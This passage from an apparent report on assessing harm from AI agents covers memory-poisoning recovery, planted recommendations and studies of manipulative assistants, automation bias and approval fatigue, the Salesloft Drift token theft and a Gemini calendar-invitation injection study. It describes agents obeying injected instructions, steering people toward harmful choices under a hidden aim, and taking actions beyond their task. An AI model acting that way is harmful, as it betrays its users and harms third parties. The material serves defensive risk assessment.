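Zhang and colleagues report high accuracy against 15 kinds of attack, including some designed to evade RAGOrigin. But the method looks for the passages that led to a wrong answer only after a user reports that answer. At the workshop, nobody could have reported it until a gate fell apart.

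Searching by origin can be much quicker if the store records where each entry came from. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a standard format for agent memory that can include each entry's source, and provides a recovery tool that removes everything from a source the owner no longer trusts. The owner can preview the removals and undo them. If the workshop learned that an email address belonged to a fraudster, it could remove everything its agent had saved from that address, including entries that looked harmless.

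A record of where a document came from doesn't prove that its contents are true. A fraudster who breaks into the real timber supplier's mailbox can send false details that carry a trusted label. Once the fraud is discovered, the label still helps people trace what else came from that mailbox that week.

### Copies of a falsehood

Deleting the bad entry may leave its content elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, lists logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts, shared memories and saved procedures as places where a deleted fact can survive. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests this by deleting a record and checking whether a model can still recover its content from a summary made before the deletion. A system that has recorded which sources went into each summary can delete all the affected summaries and rebuild them from the remaining records. The benchmark's records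 of these links are complete, so its results are an upper limit on what real systems could achieve.

Real systems may have no such links. *Always-On Agents* notes that a system which condenses its memories into loose summaries has already destroyed the record of their sources that a clean-up would need. If an agent's notes contain only "supplier details checked and correct", nobody can tell from them which document the agent checked.

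Ordinary testing may not reveal remnants of deleted information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that an agent can complete a task successfully while a deleted fact still shapes its answer, and recommends testing deletion separately. The workshop would do this by correcting the product sheet, then asking the agent for a quote on a garden gate and checking which glue it chooses.

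### Which actions relied on it

Provenance is a record of where information came from and what later used it. Most organisations keep some log of their agents' tool calls, but these logs often lack the provenance needed for a clean-up. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent's session as a graph, with events as points and the flow of information as lines between them. A tool-call log records the events and when they happened, but not how information flowed between them.

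At the workshop, a log might show that the agent opened four product sheets at 10:02 and sent a quote at 10:05, but not which sheet determined the choice of glue. If the log also recorded that, the owner could search for quotes that used the changed version of the sheet and find nine. Otherwise, the owner has to check every quote sent since the sheet changed, or every quote the agent has ever sent if the folder doesn't keep old versions and the owner doesn't know when the change happened.

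Whether a clean-up is practical can depend on how many actions need review. Suppose a larger firm's agent sends 2,000 quotes in the same period and each takes 15 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours. If the firm can identify 40 quotes that used the false sheet, it can review just those in 10 hours.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that some organisations can't lawfully keep complete traces of an agent's work, and that others shouldn't because the traces could do more harm than they prevent. Full copies of everything an agent has read would be an attractive target for another attack like EchoLeak. A list of document names and version numbers beside each action is much less sensitive and would have been enough for the workshop.

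### Redoing the work

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that follows such links. Once someone identifies a memory as false, the system traces the claims, plans, tool calls and answers that depended on it. It keeps any claim or plan that also has support from an unaffected source, discards the rest and redoes only the steps needed for a correct answer. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o on 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support tasks in which a false memory had already changed the answer.

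| Method | Correct answer after repair | Still correct when asked again | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 61 | 49 | 4.0 |
| Ask a language model what to repair | 116 | 102 | 9.8 |
| Follow the links, redo the affected steps | 128 | 94 | 5.7 |
| Follow the links, redo nearly everything | 126 | 117 | 24.0 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise their method's 128 immediate successes, which were more than the other methods achieved and took fairly few model calls. The second-to-last column matters more to an organisation that will keep using the same memory. In 34 of those 128 cases, the answer was wrong again when the researchers repeated the user's last request with the repaired memory. Redoing nearly everything gave the most lasting repairs but took about four times as many model calls.

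The repair system works only if somebody has already found the false memory and the agent's software has recorded which memories were used in which steps. Many organisations do not meet these conditions. Missing links between memories and steps can leave contaminated results in place, and false links can cause unnecessary rework. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, still classes recovery as an open problem.

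The system also repairs only the agent's own records, so it could correct the nine quotes but not the gates. For actions with outside effects, provenance identifies the people to contact and the payments to recover.

An organisation can test beforehand whether it could produce such a list by picking a document the agent used last month, supposing it was false, and asking for every answer, record and payment that relied on it. The assessment should include how long this takes, alongside the time needed to restore a backup.

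## Influence on human decisions: biased recommendations and approvals

A false entry in an agent's memory can also do harm through the people who take the agent's advice. This can happen even if the agent has no authority to act, because a person signs the contract or writes the prescription. People also rely on what an agent tells them when they approve its requests, so the quality of their judgement matters there as well.

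### Planted recommendations

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were planting recommendations for themselves in the memories of AI assistants, a practice it named "AI recommendation poisoning". A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that saves this instruction will treat it as the reader's own preference in later conversations.

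Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Anyone can download a software package that supplies the buttons.

These figures are for attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any buyer chose differently as a result. The prompts worked better on some assistants than on others, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The report's most alarming example is a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a poisoned recommendation.

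### What a biased assistant does to choices

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effect on buyers, which Microsoft did not. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chat assistant. A random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored", so readers choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

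| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books shown first in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with the assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with the assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

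The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The warning and labels doubled this score, but their effect on what people chose was small and not statistically significant. Results were similar across the five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The large effect appeared when the assistant argued for the sponsored books, and merely showing them first made little difference. An instruction to remember a company as a trusted source could lead an assistant either to list that company first or to argue for it, so the 61.2% is a poor estimate of what the 31 companies Microsoft identified achieved. The most aggressive prompts, which put whole passages of marketing copy into memory, are probably closer to persuasion.

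In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 participants to financial decisions, such as what to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, which participants rated before and after talking to an AI assistant. One assistant tried to help, another had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

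In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-aim assistant and 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the rates were 62.3% and 35.8% according to the paper's abstract, but 61.4% and 28.3% according to its results section. The effect in the financial scenarios is therefore about 27 or 33 percentage points, which is large either way. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own money.

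The tactics did not increase the share of harmful switches, so an attacker who can plant a goal in an assistant may not need any knowledge of persuasion. Most participants also rated the hidden-aim assistant as helpful (about 87% in the financial scenarios), so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to detect tampering.

Such results may not fully carry over to other settings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. The comparison group read information cards that were also one-sided, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to slanted information. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the size of the change varied by topic and country. It did not consistently sway more people when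 it used manipulative techniques more often. An assessor will therefore learn little about the effect of an agent's messages by searching them for pressure tactics.

### Doctors with a wrong assistant

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects professionals from this bias. The study involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a random half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

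Doctors offered chatbot advice that was sound in three cases and altered in three others scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the loss on the altered cases was about 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

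Experience reduces the effect of wrong recommendations but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the product's credibility. An attacker could exploit the same kind of trust by waiting until people relied on an agent before tampering with it.

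Showing sources has mixed effects. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an assistant's answer with citations and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

When doctors were right and the assistant was wrong, the doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only eight of 23 where one did. These samples are small, and the errors were the assistant's own, not the result of an attack. But someone who poisons a knowledge base supplies such a citation, and a doctor who checks it will find that it says what the assistant claims. Explanations do not reliably prevent the problem either. *AI Consilium*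 (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when visual explanations came with them.

Other medical trials have found little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in 0.2% of observations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which researchers compared doctors' notes with and without the chatbot's help and found no sign of copying.

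The pathology result is compatible with the experiments on planted errors because it depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow its errors. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 1% of cases and doctors follow its wrong advice in a fifth of those. The harm rate is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2%. If an attacker makes the assistant wrong in 30% of cases and doctors still follow a fifth of its errors, the rate rises to 6%. A good safety record in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that a compromised system would be safe.

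### Clicking "approve"

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably for harmless commands. Users are capable of refusing, because they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

A controlled experiment in the same post is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

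The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic was also making the case for a change to its own product. From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans use an automated check by default instead of asking the user. In the experiment, this check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%.

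Anthropic's figures also show that the testers would have added little to the software check. They refused six of the 116 commands the software let through, so using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Those six were about 5% of what the software missed, compared with the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, which suggests that a command that gets past the software is also more likely to get past a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

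People outside the software industry approve many agent actions that they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these. The figure drops to 32% without one of the seven, a harmless call to the airport that nearly everyone allowed.

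Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw fewer requests, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than asking about everything. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But showing people fewer requests doesn't guarantee that they will examine the remaining ones more closely. Participants in all groups reported feeling in control.

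### What helps people notice

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people notice when an agent they are working with is working against them. The 303 participants carried out tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, an AI travel agent inflated a price to favour a competing vendor.

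With a single warning at the start, participants noticed anything odd in 8.6% of cases. A reminder beside each answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted them when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25%. The exact differences between these rates are not very reliable, because the paper is inconsistent about how many people saw each kind of warning. Participants with technical expertise did no better than the rest.

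The interruption helped most where checking was easy. The share of people who noticed the attack rose from 6% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 8% to 15% for travel bookings. People who saw the reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected system.

Better information at the moment of approval seems to help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

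They gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval screen showed:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
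| The same facts, arranged to state the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving reviewers the facts produced most of the improvement. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain because its statistical interval includes zero. With each of the two fuller screens, reviewers still approved seven of 30 requests in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Real reviewers would probably do worse throughout, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a higher share than in almost any workplace.

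A second opinion can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light would presumably be less useful if all the models had read the same poisoned document.

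### When a reviewer lowers severity

When a person reviews an agent's actions but catches only some harmful requests, harm becomes less likely but no less severe. Human approval justifies a lower severity rating only if the reviewer is reliable enough to stop an attacker from causing the damage. To be that reliable, the reviewer needs information, time and the independence to refuse requests.

Suppose the joinery workshop makes its bookkeeper approve every payment. The forged timber invoice would look as normal on an approval screen as it did in Friday's summary. To stop the fraud, the bookkeeper would have to know that an email had led to a change in the supplier's bank details that week. That information should come from a record the agent can't write to. Hossain and colleagues' system applies this principle by building its approval screen from a log of what the agent did, never from the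 agent's own description of its actions.

At 33 seconds per request, a person needs over nine hours to review 1,000 requests, not counting any phone calls. The workshop's eight payments a month are easy to review, but a company whose staff approve requests all day will get the level of attention that Anthropic measured after the fiftieth prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that how closely practitioners monitor an agent depends partly on time and fatigue.

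Independence means the bookkeeper can check the request without relying on the agent, for instance by phoning the supplier, and can delay a payment even when the owner wants the timber by Monday. If the bank also refuses to pay any new account until the bookkeeper has confirmed it, the workshop has good reason to lower its severity rating for forged bank details. The rating for other mistakes, such as paying the right supplier twice, should not change.

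### Estimating harm from influence

For advice, there is no token or spending limit from which to read off the worst loss. An assessor can begin with the number of decisions people would make on the agent's advice before anyone noticed a bias. The number of decisions changed is then roughly

decisions × (share choosing badly with bias − share choosing badly without it)

Suppose a company's staff make 400 purchases a year with an assistant's help, and a vendor biases the assistant all year. With the figures from Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the vendor would gain 400 × (0.612 − 0.224), or about 155 purchases. If each wasted $50, the company would lose about $7,750. Book choices are only a rough guide to office purchasing, so it would be sensible to also repeat the calculation with a much smaller effect.

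An average loss, such as $50, is a reasonable measure of the harm from biased recommendations about office supplies, but not about decisions that differ widely in importance. A hospital's AI assistant may answer hundreds of questions about opening hours and one about whether a mole needs a biopsy. The assessor should count the serious decisions separately, because a bias affecting only those would hardly change the average.

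Errors that occur together are worse than the same number of scattered ones. Suppose a lender has 40 branches, and each branch manager has a one-in-twenty chance each year of adopting a bad rule that wrongly rejects 50 applicants. If the managers err independently, the lender can expect about two bad branches and 100 wrongly rejected people a year. If all 40 rely on one assistant with the same chance of going wrong, the long-run average is still 100 a year, but all the wrongful rejections fall in occasional bad years, with 2,000 in each. In those years, no branch has different results that might make someone suspicious. A poisoned memory that belongs to one user is much less dangerous in this respect than a poisoned document that every user's assistant reads.

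People may stick with a choice even after learning that it was influenced. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or take a dollar, then told them which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups that had faced persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points, from roughly a third. Some people may have kept the book because they liked it. Even so, a company that discovers a biased assistant should reopen the affected decisions itself, because telling staff about the bias will probably change few of them.

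The person harmed is often somebody other than the user. If hidden text in one CV moves that applicant up an agent's ranking, the recruiter sees a plausible shortlist, and the candidates who lost their places receive only a rejection. Canada's government considers the effects on such people when it sets impact levels for automated administrative decisions, but a private employer's assessment may omit them. The candidates can appeal only if the employer tells them that an agent ranked the CVs, keeps the ranking and the files used to produce it, and gives somebody the power to reopen the decision. By then another person may have started the job, and the employer can offer compensation at most.

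## Stolen agent credentials and their downstream effects: Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, intruders copied data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts using access tokens that belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors. Many also connect it to Salesforce, the online service where their sales and support staff keep customer records.

The intruders stole the tokens from Drift's maker, Salesloft, and used them directly, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped them. The case matters for AI agents because the attackers used the agent's standing authority, which exists even when the agent is idle.

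The tokens used OAuth, a common standard for giving one program access to another without sharing a password. An administrator approves the connection once, and Salesforce issues tokens that Drift presents from then on. A thief with such a token needs neither a password nor a second login step, because the login has already happened.

### How the intruders got the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and posted the findings on its Trust Center. The intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code from it and added a guest user, then entered the part of AWS, Amazon's cloud, where Drift ran and where the tokens for customers' connections were stored.

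CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or from there into AWS. According to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), the intruder got into AWS using keys stored in the GitHub code. SpecterOps says its account is partly speculative, but Mandiant reported in its final summary that the intruder searched GitHub for secrets and took some.

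### Five days in Cloudflare's support records

Cloudflare (2025), which protects and speeds up other companies' websites, published an unusually detailed account of what the intruder did next. The company used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it, and kept customers' support cases in Salesforce.

The intruder first logged in on the evening of 12 August. Over the next four days, they listed the types of records in the account, counted them, and looked up Salesforce's request limit. On 17 August, the intruder exported the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

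The export included customers' contact details and their correspondence with support staff, but no attachments. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send passwords or keys, but some had pasted them into their messages. Cloudflare staff searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which let programs manage a customer's Cloudflare services. The staff replaced all the tokens and found no suspicious activity involving them.

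As at PocketOS, the credential gave more access than the job seems to have required. A chat window for website visitors doesn't obviously need to export years of support correspondence.

### What the thieves were looking for

Google's researchers concluded that the attackers' main purpose was to collect more credentials. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud database service. Such secrets are easy to find. For example, a plain text search picks out long-term AWS keys because their identifiers start with AKIA.

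Each secret can open a system that has no connection to Drift. If a Cloudflare customer had pasted a working API token into a support message, the thief could have used it to change that customer's settings.

The attackers may have begun testing stolen secrets almost at once. On 9 August, someone tried a Cloudflare customer's API token, but it didn't work. The attempt came from the same internet address as the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account three days later. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from but suggests it may have been in data stolen from another Drift customer. That is possible, since Google dates the first thefts to 8 August.

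### How many organisations

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, and this became the usual figure. It is not a count of organisations with confirmed thefts, or of those where somebody used a stolen secret. Later reports blur this distinction. For example, SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) gives "up to 700 victims" for a year-long campaign that also included tricking employees into approving a malicious app.

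The attackers claimed to have stolen 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, according to Dissent (2025), in *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks*. The number of companies is close to Google's figure, but people demanding a ransom have good reason to exaggerate the number of records. It was also unclear at first whether those claiming the theft had committed it. Around the start of September, a Google analyst told Krebs on Security (2025) that no compelling evidence linked the theft to ShinyHunters, an extortion group.

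The intruders also stole tokens for services other than Salesforce, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. On 9 August they used some of these tokens to read email in what Larsen and colleagues call "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens could open only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

### Revoked, but not recovered

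| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Start of the intrusion at Salesloft, according to Mandiant |
| 8 August | First known theft from a customer's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | Export of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 18 August | Last known theft from Salesforce |
| 20 August | Salesloft detects a problem and revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
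| 26 August | Google publishes its warning |
| 28 August | Google extends the warning to every token stored in Drift |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, until 16 September |

Revoking a token prevents further use but does not recover data that has already been copied. Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens the same day it detected the problem, about five months after the intrusion began. The last known theft had happened two days earlier, and Cloudflare's support cases had been stolen three days before the revocation.

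Cloudflare could limit the thief's use of the 104 stolen tokens by replacing them, but only because it had issued them itself. It replaced them between 26 and 29 August, so any that had been valid had stayed usable for nine to twelve days after the export. A customer who had pasted in an AWS key had to replace it themselves, and Cloudflare's warning arrived 16 days after the theft. The names, phone numbers and descriptions of customers' systems can't be replaced, and a fraudster can use them to write a convincing email.

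Some of Drift's connections used API keys instead of OAuth tokens. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers had to cancel each API key at the service that issued it. A customer without a list of those keys would first have had to make one.

The early notices made this harder. Krebs on Security notes that on 20 August Salesloft told customers about a security issue but not that anyone had stolen tokens. Salesloft also assured customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. Eight days later, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every connected token as potentially compromised.

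The same notice asked administrators to disconnect Drift from Salesforce and reconnect it. Reconnecting creates a new token, and Salesloft had not yet established how the intruder had taken the old ones. If the intruder still had access to Drift's stored tokens, the new ones would have been exposed too. There is no evidence that this happened, but Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs to 5 September, more than two weeks after the revocation. A company that revokes an agent's stolen token should find out how it was taken before issuing another.

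Cutting off access also disrupted customers' work. Drift's chat window was missing from their websites for 11 days. As a precaution, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product, where Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance, and users lost access to current deals and forecasts. An organisation that has never worked without its agent may hesitate to revoke the agent's credentials when it should.

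Customers might have prevented the theft by setting Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from the IP addresses that Salesloft publishes for Drift's genuine traffic. This restriction would probably have blocked the logins that Cloudflare recorded, but an intruder inside Drift's own AWS environment might have been able to send requests from an approved address.

### Later attacks, claims and costs

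In October, a group calling itself Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters threatened to extort hundreds of organisations over the Drift data. Salesforce told customers it would not pay (Bloomberg, *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion*, 2025). The group had already named more than three dozen companies on a website. Those listings should not count as effects of the Drift theft, because Krebs on Security (2025) traces them to an earlier campaign in which criminals phoned employees and persuaded them to connect a malicious app.

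The most serious possible consequence of the Drift theft is a second wave of thefts through Gainsight, a customer-management software company that was itself a victim. In November 2025, someone used tokens issued to Gainsight's Salesforce app to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected accounts. The attackers claimed they got into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

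The evidence for that claim is thin. The Hacker News (2025) reported that requests in both attacks carried the same label, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". But a program can put any text in that label, and Google had published this one in August, so a different group could have copied it.

Gainsight's chief technology officer, Parameswaran, gives reasons for doubt. The attackers sent Mandiant a file of 285 tokens, the newest from August 2023. Investigators could not find out where the file came from, and Gainsight's logs, which went back one year, showed no sign of the theft. Parameswaran infers that someone took the tokens more than two years earlier.

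That doesn't quite follow, because the age of the tokens shows only when the list was made. Someone could have found an old list in data stolen in August 2025. The link to Drift is therefore possible but unproven, and an assessor should record the 200 accounts separately. The tokens had no expiry date. The oldest in the file was issued in October 2017 and could still have worked eight years later, unless its owner had revoked it. Gainsight's tokens now renew every few hours.

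Legal claims also need careful attribution. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports a proposed class action against Salesloft and its customer AppFolio over the August breach. Dozens of other lawsuits concern data stolen from Salesforce customers, but Bloomberg Law's *Only TransUnion Cases Set to Merge Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025) describes these as arising from separate attacks on employees. In March 2026, Drift's owner announced that it would gradually retire the product. Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026) presents this as part of a partnership with 1mind, another AI company, so counting it as an effect of the breach would be a guess.

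### Counting downstream effects

The history of Drift suggests a way to count downstream effects before an incident. SpecterOps distinguishes an access graph, which records who can open what, from an attack graph, which also records what each opened thing makes possible. "Drift can read support cases" belongs in the first. The second continues from the support cases to the API tokens inside them, and from the tokens to customers' websites. An assessor can build a small attack graph in four steps:

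1. List the systems that the agent's credentials open, and the places where anyone stores those credentials.
2. For each system, list the secrets it holds and the decisions people or programs make from its data.
3. Follow each secret or decision to the next system or person, and repeat, but only while a credible path exists.
4. Mark every supplier whose failure would affect many customers at once.

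The third step limits the list by ending a path where there is evidence that the attacker could not continue. The security company Sophos used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, so the path from Drift to its Salesforce records ended there (Sophos, 2025). Sophos still replaced its Drift-related secrets, since those could have given access to something else. Another path ended at the Cloudflare token that failed on 9 August. A belief that nobody would bother to continue does not end a path, because that concerns likelihood.

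Suppose the joinery workshop puts a chat agent on its website and connects the agent to its customer records. The chat supplier stores the token for this connection, which lets anyone holding it read every record but not change any.

```
Chat supplier's token store
└─ Workshop's customer records (read only)
   ├─ Password for the timber merchant's site, still valid
   │    └─ Orders on account, up to $4,000
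   ├─ Password for the web host, changed in May
   │    └─ STOP: no longer works
   ├─ 25 customers who owe a $400 deposit
   │    └─ Fake payment requests, up to $10,000
   ├─ Fitters' schedule, based on the records
   │    └─ STOP: the token cannot change it
   └─ Workshop's bank account
        └─ STOP: no bank credential in the records
```

Two attacks are still possible. A thief could order up to $4,000 of timber at the workshop's expense. The thief could also email 25 customers with the correct details of their orders and ask for the deposit, which would cost them up to $10,000 if they all paid. An assessor should list the two losses separately as well as adding them up, because the first would fall on the workshop and the second on its customers.

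The drawing also shows what to fix. The workshop can close the first path in a minute by deleting the timber merchant's password from the records, but only before the theft. After the theft, it has to change the password. The second path is harder to close because the workshop needs to know who owes it money, although it could limit the chat agent's token to new enquiries.

It helps to keep separate totals for what an attacker could reach, what they did reach, and what caused known harm. At Cloudflare, the attacker copied the text of the support cases, which contained 104 API tokens, none of them known to have been misused. Reporting both the 104 exposed tokens and the zero known misuses indicates how far the theft could have spread without exaggerating the known harm. If two records contain the same password, the system it opens should be counted once. Version 4 of CVSS, the scoring system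 applied to EchoLeak, also rates harm to "subsequent systems", but by severity rather than the number of systems affected.

### One supplier, hundreds of customers

Each Drift customer could have drawn such a graph accurately and still have missed that hundreds of others depended on the same store of tokens. SpecterOps applies the clean source principle from security engineering, which requires anything a system depends on for its security to be as trustworthy as the system itself. Salesforce customers that connected Drift came to depend on Salesloft's AWS environment, and through it on Salesloft's GitHub account, which they could not inspect.

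Concentration also changes who is worth attacking. Suppose a break-in costs a thief $20,000 in time and tools, and the workshop's customer records are worth $500. The workshop alone would not be worth attacking. But if a chat supplier holds tokens for 700 similar firms, a single break-in at the supplier yields records worth $350,000. The workshop is then exposed to a thief it would not have attracted by itself, so its own size is a poor guide to its risk.

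Many victims also need help at the same time. Cloudflare, a large company with its own security researchers, heard from Salesforce and Salesloft three days after the tokens were revoked. A small firm would have needed the same information but would have had fewer people to act on it.

Customers with security expertise are vulnerable too. In June 2026, attackers breached Klue, a market-intelligence company, and used its connections to take customers' sales data from Salesforce. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity companies were affected.

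A body that oversees many firms can see how many of them depend on the same supplier, which a single customer can't. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, asks its members which outside suppliers they use. After the Gainsight attack, it used the answers to contact firms that had reported a link to Gainsight. It also warned members that they might be exposed through a supplier's Salesforce account even if they had no Salesforce account themselves. A company can do a smaller version of this by asking each of its suppliers which chat agents and other connected apps can read the data it has given them.

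## A threat analysis of a personal assistant: the Gemini calendar-invitation study

The tokens stolen from Drift gave access only to other software, but a personal assistant may also control the lights, boiler and windows in its user's home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) assessed what an outsider could do to users of Google's Gemini assistants by sending them an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document.

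The researchers experimented only on their own accounts. The injected instructions took effect when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up. The consequences included spam, a deleted calendar event, and disclosure of meeting titles, an email's subject line and the user's location. Gemini also switched on a boiler, opened windows and started a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

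The full list has 14 outcomes, and the paper describes experiments for 11 of them. For disinformation, it relies on someone else's earlier demonstration. Phishing and a self-spreading worm are inferred from attacks that worked.

### From the calendar to the windows

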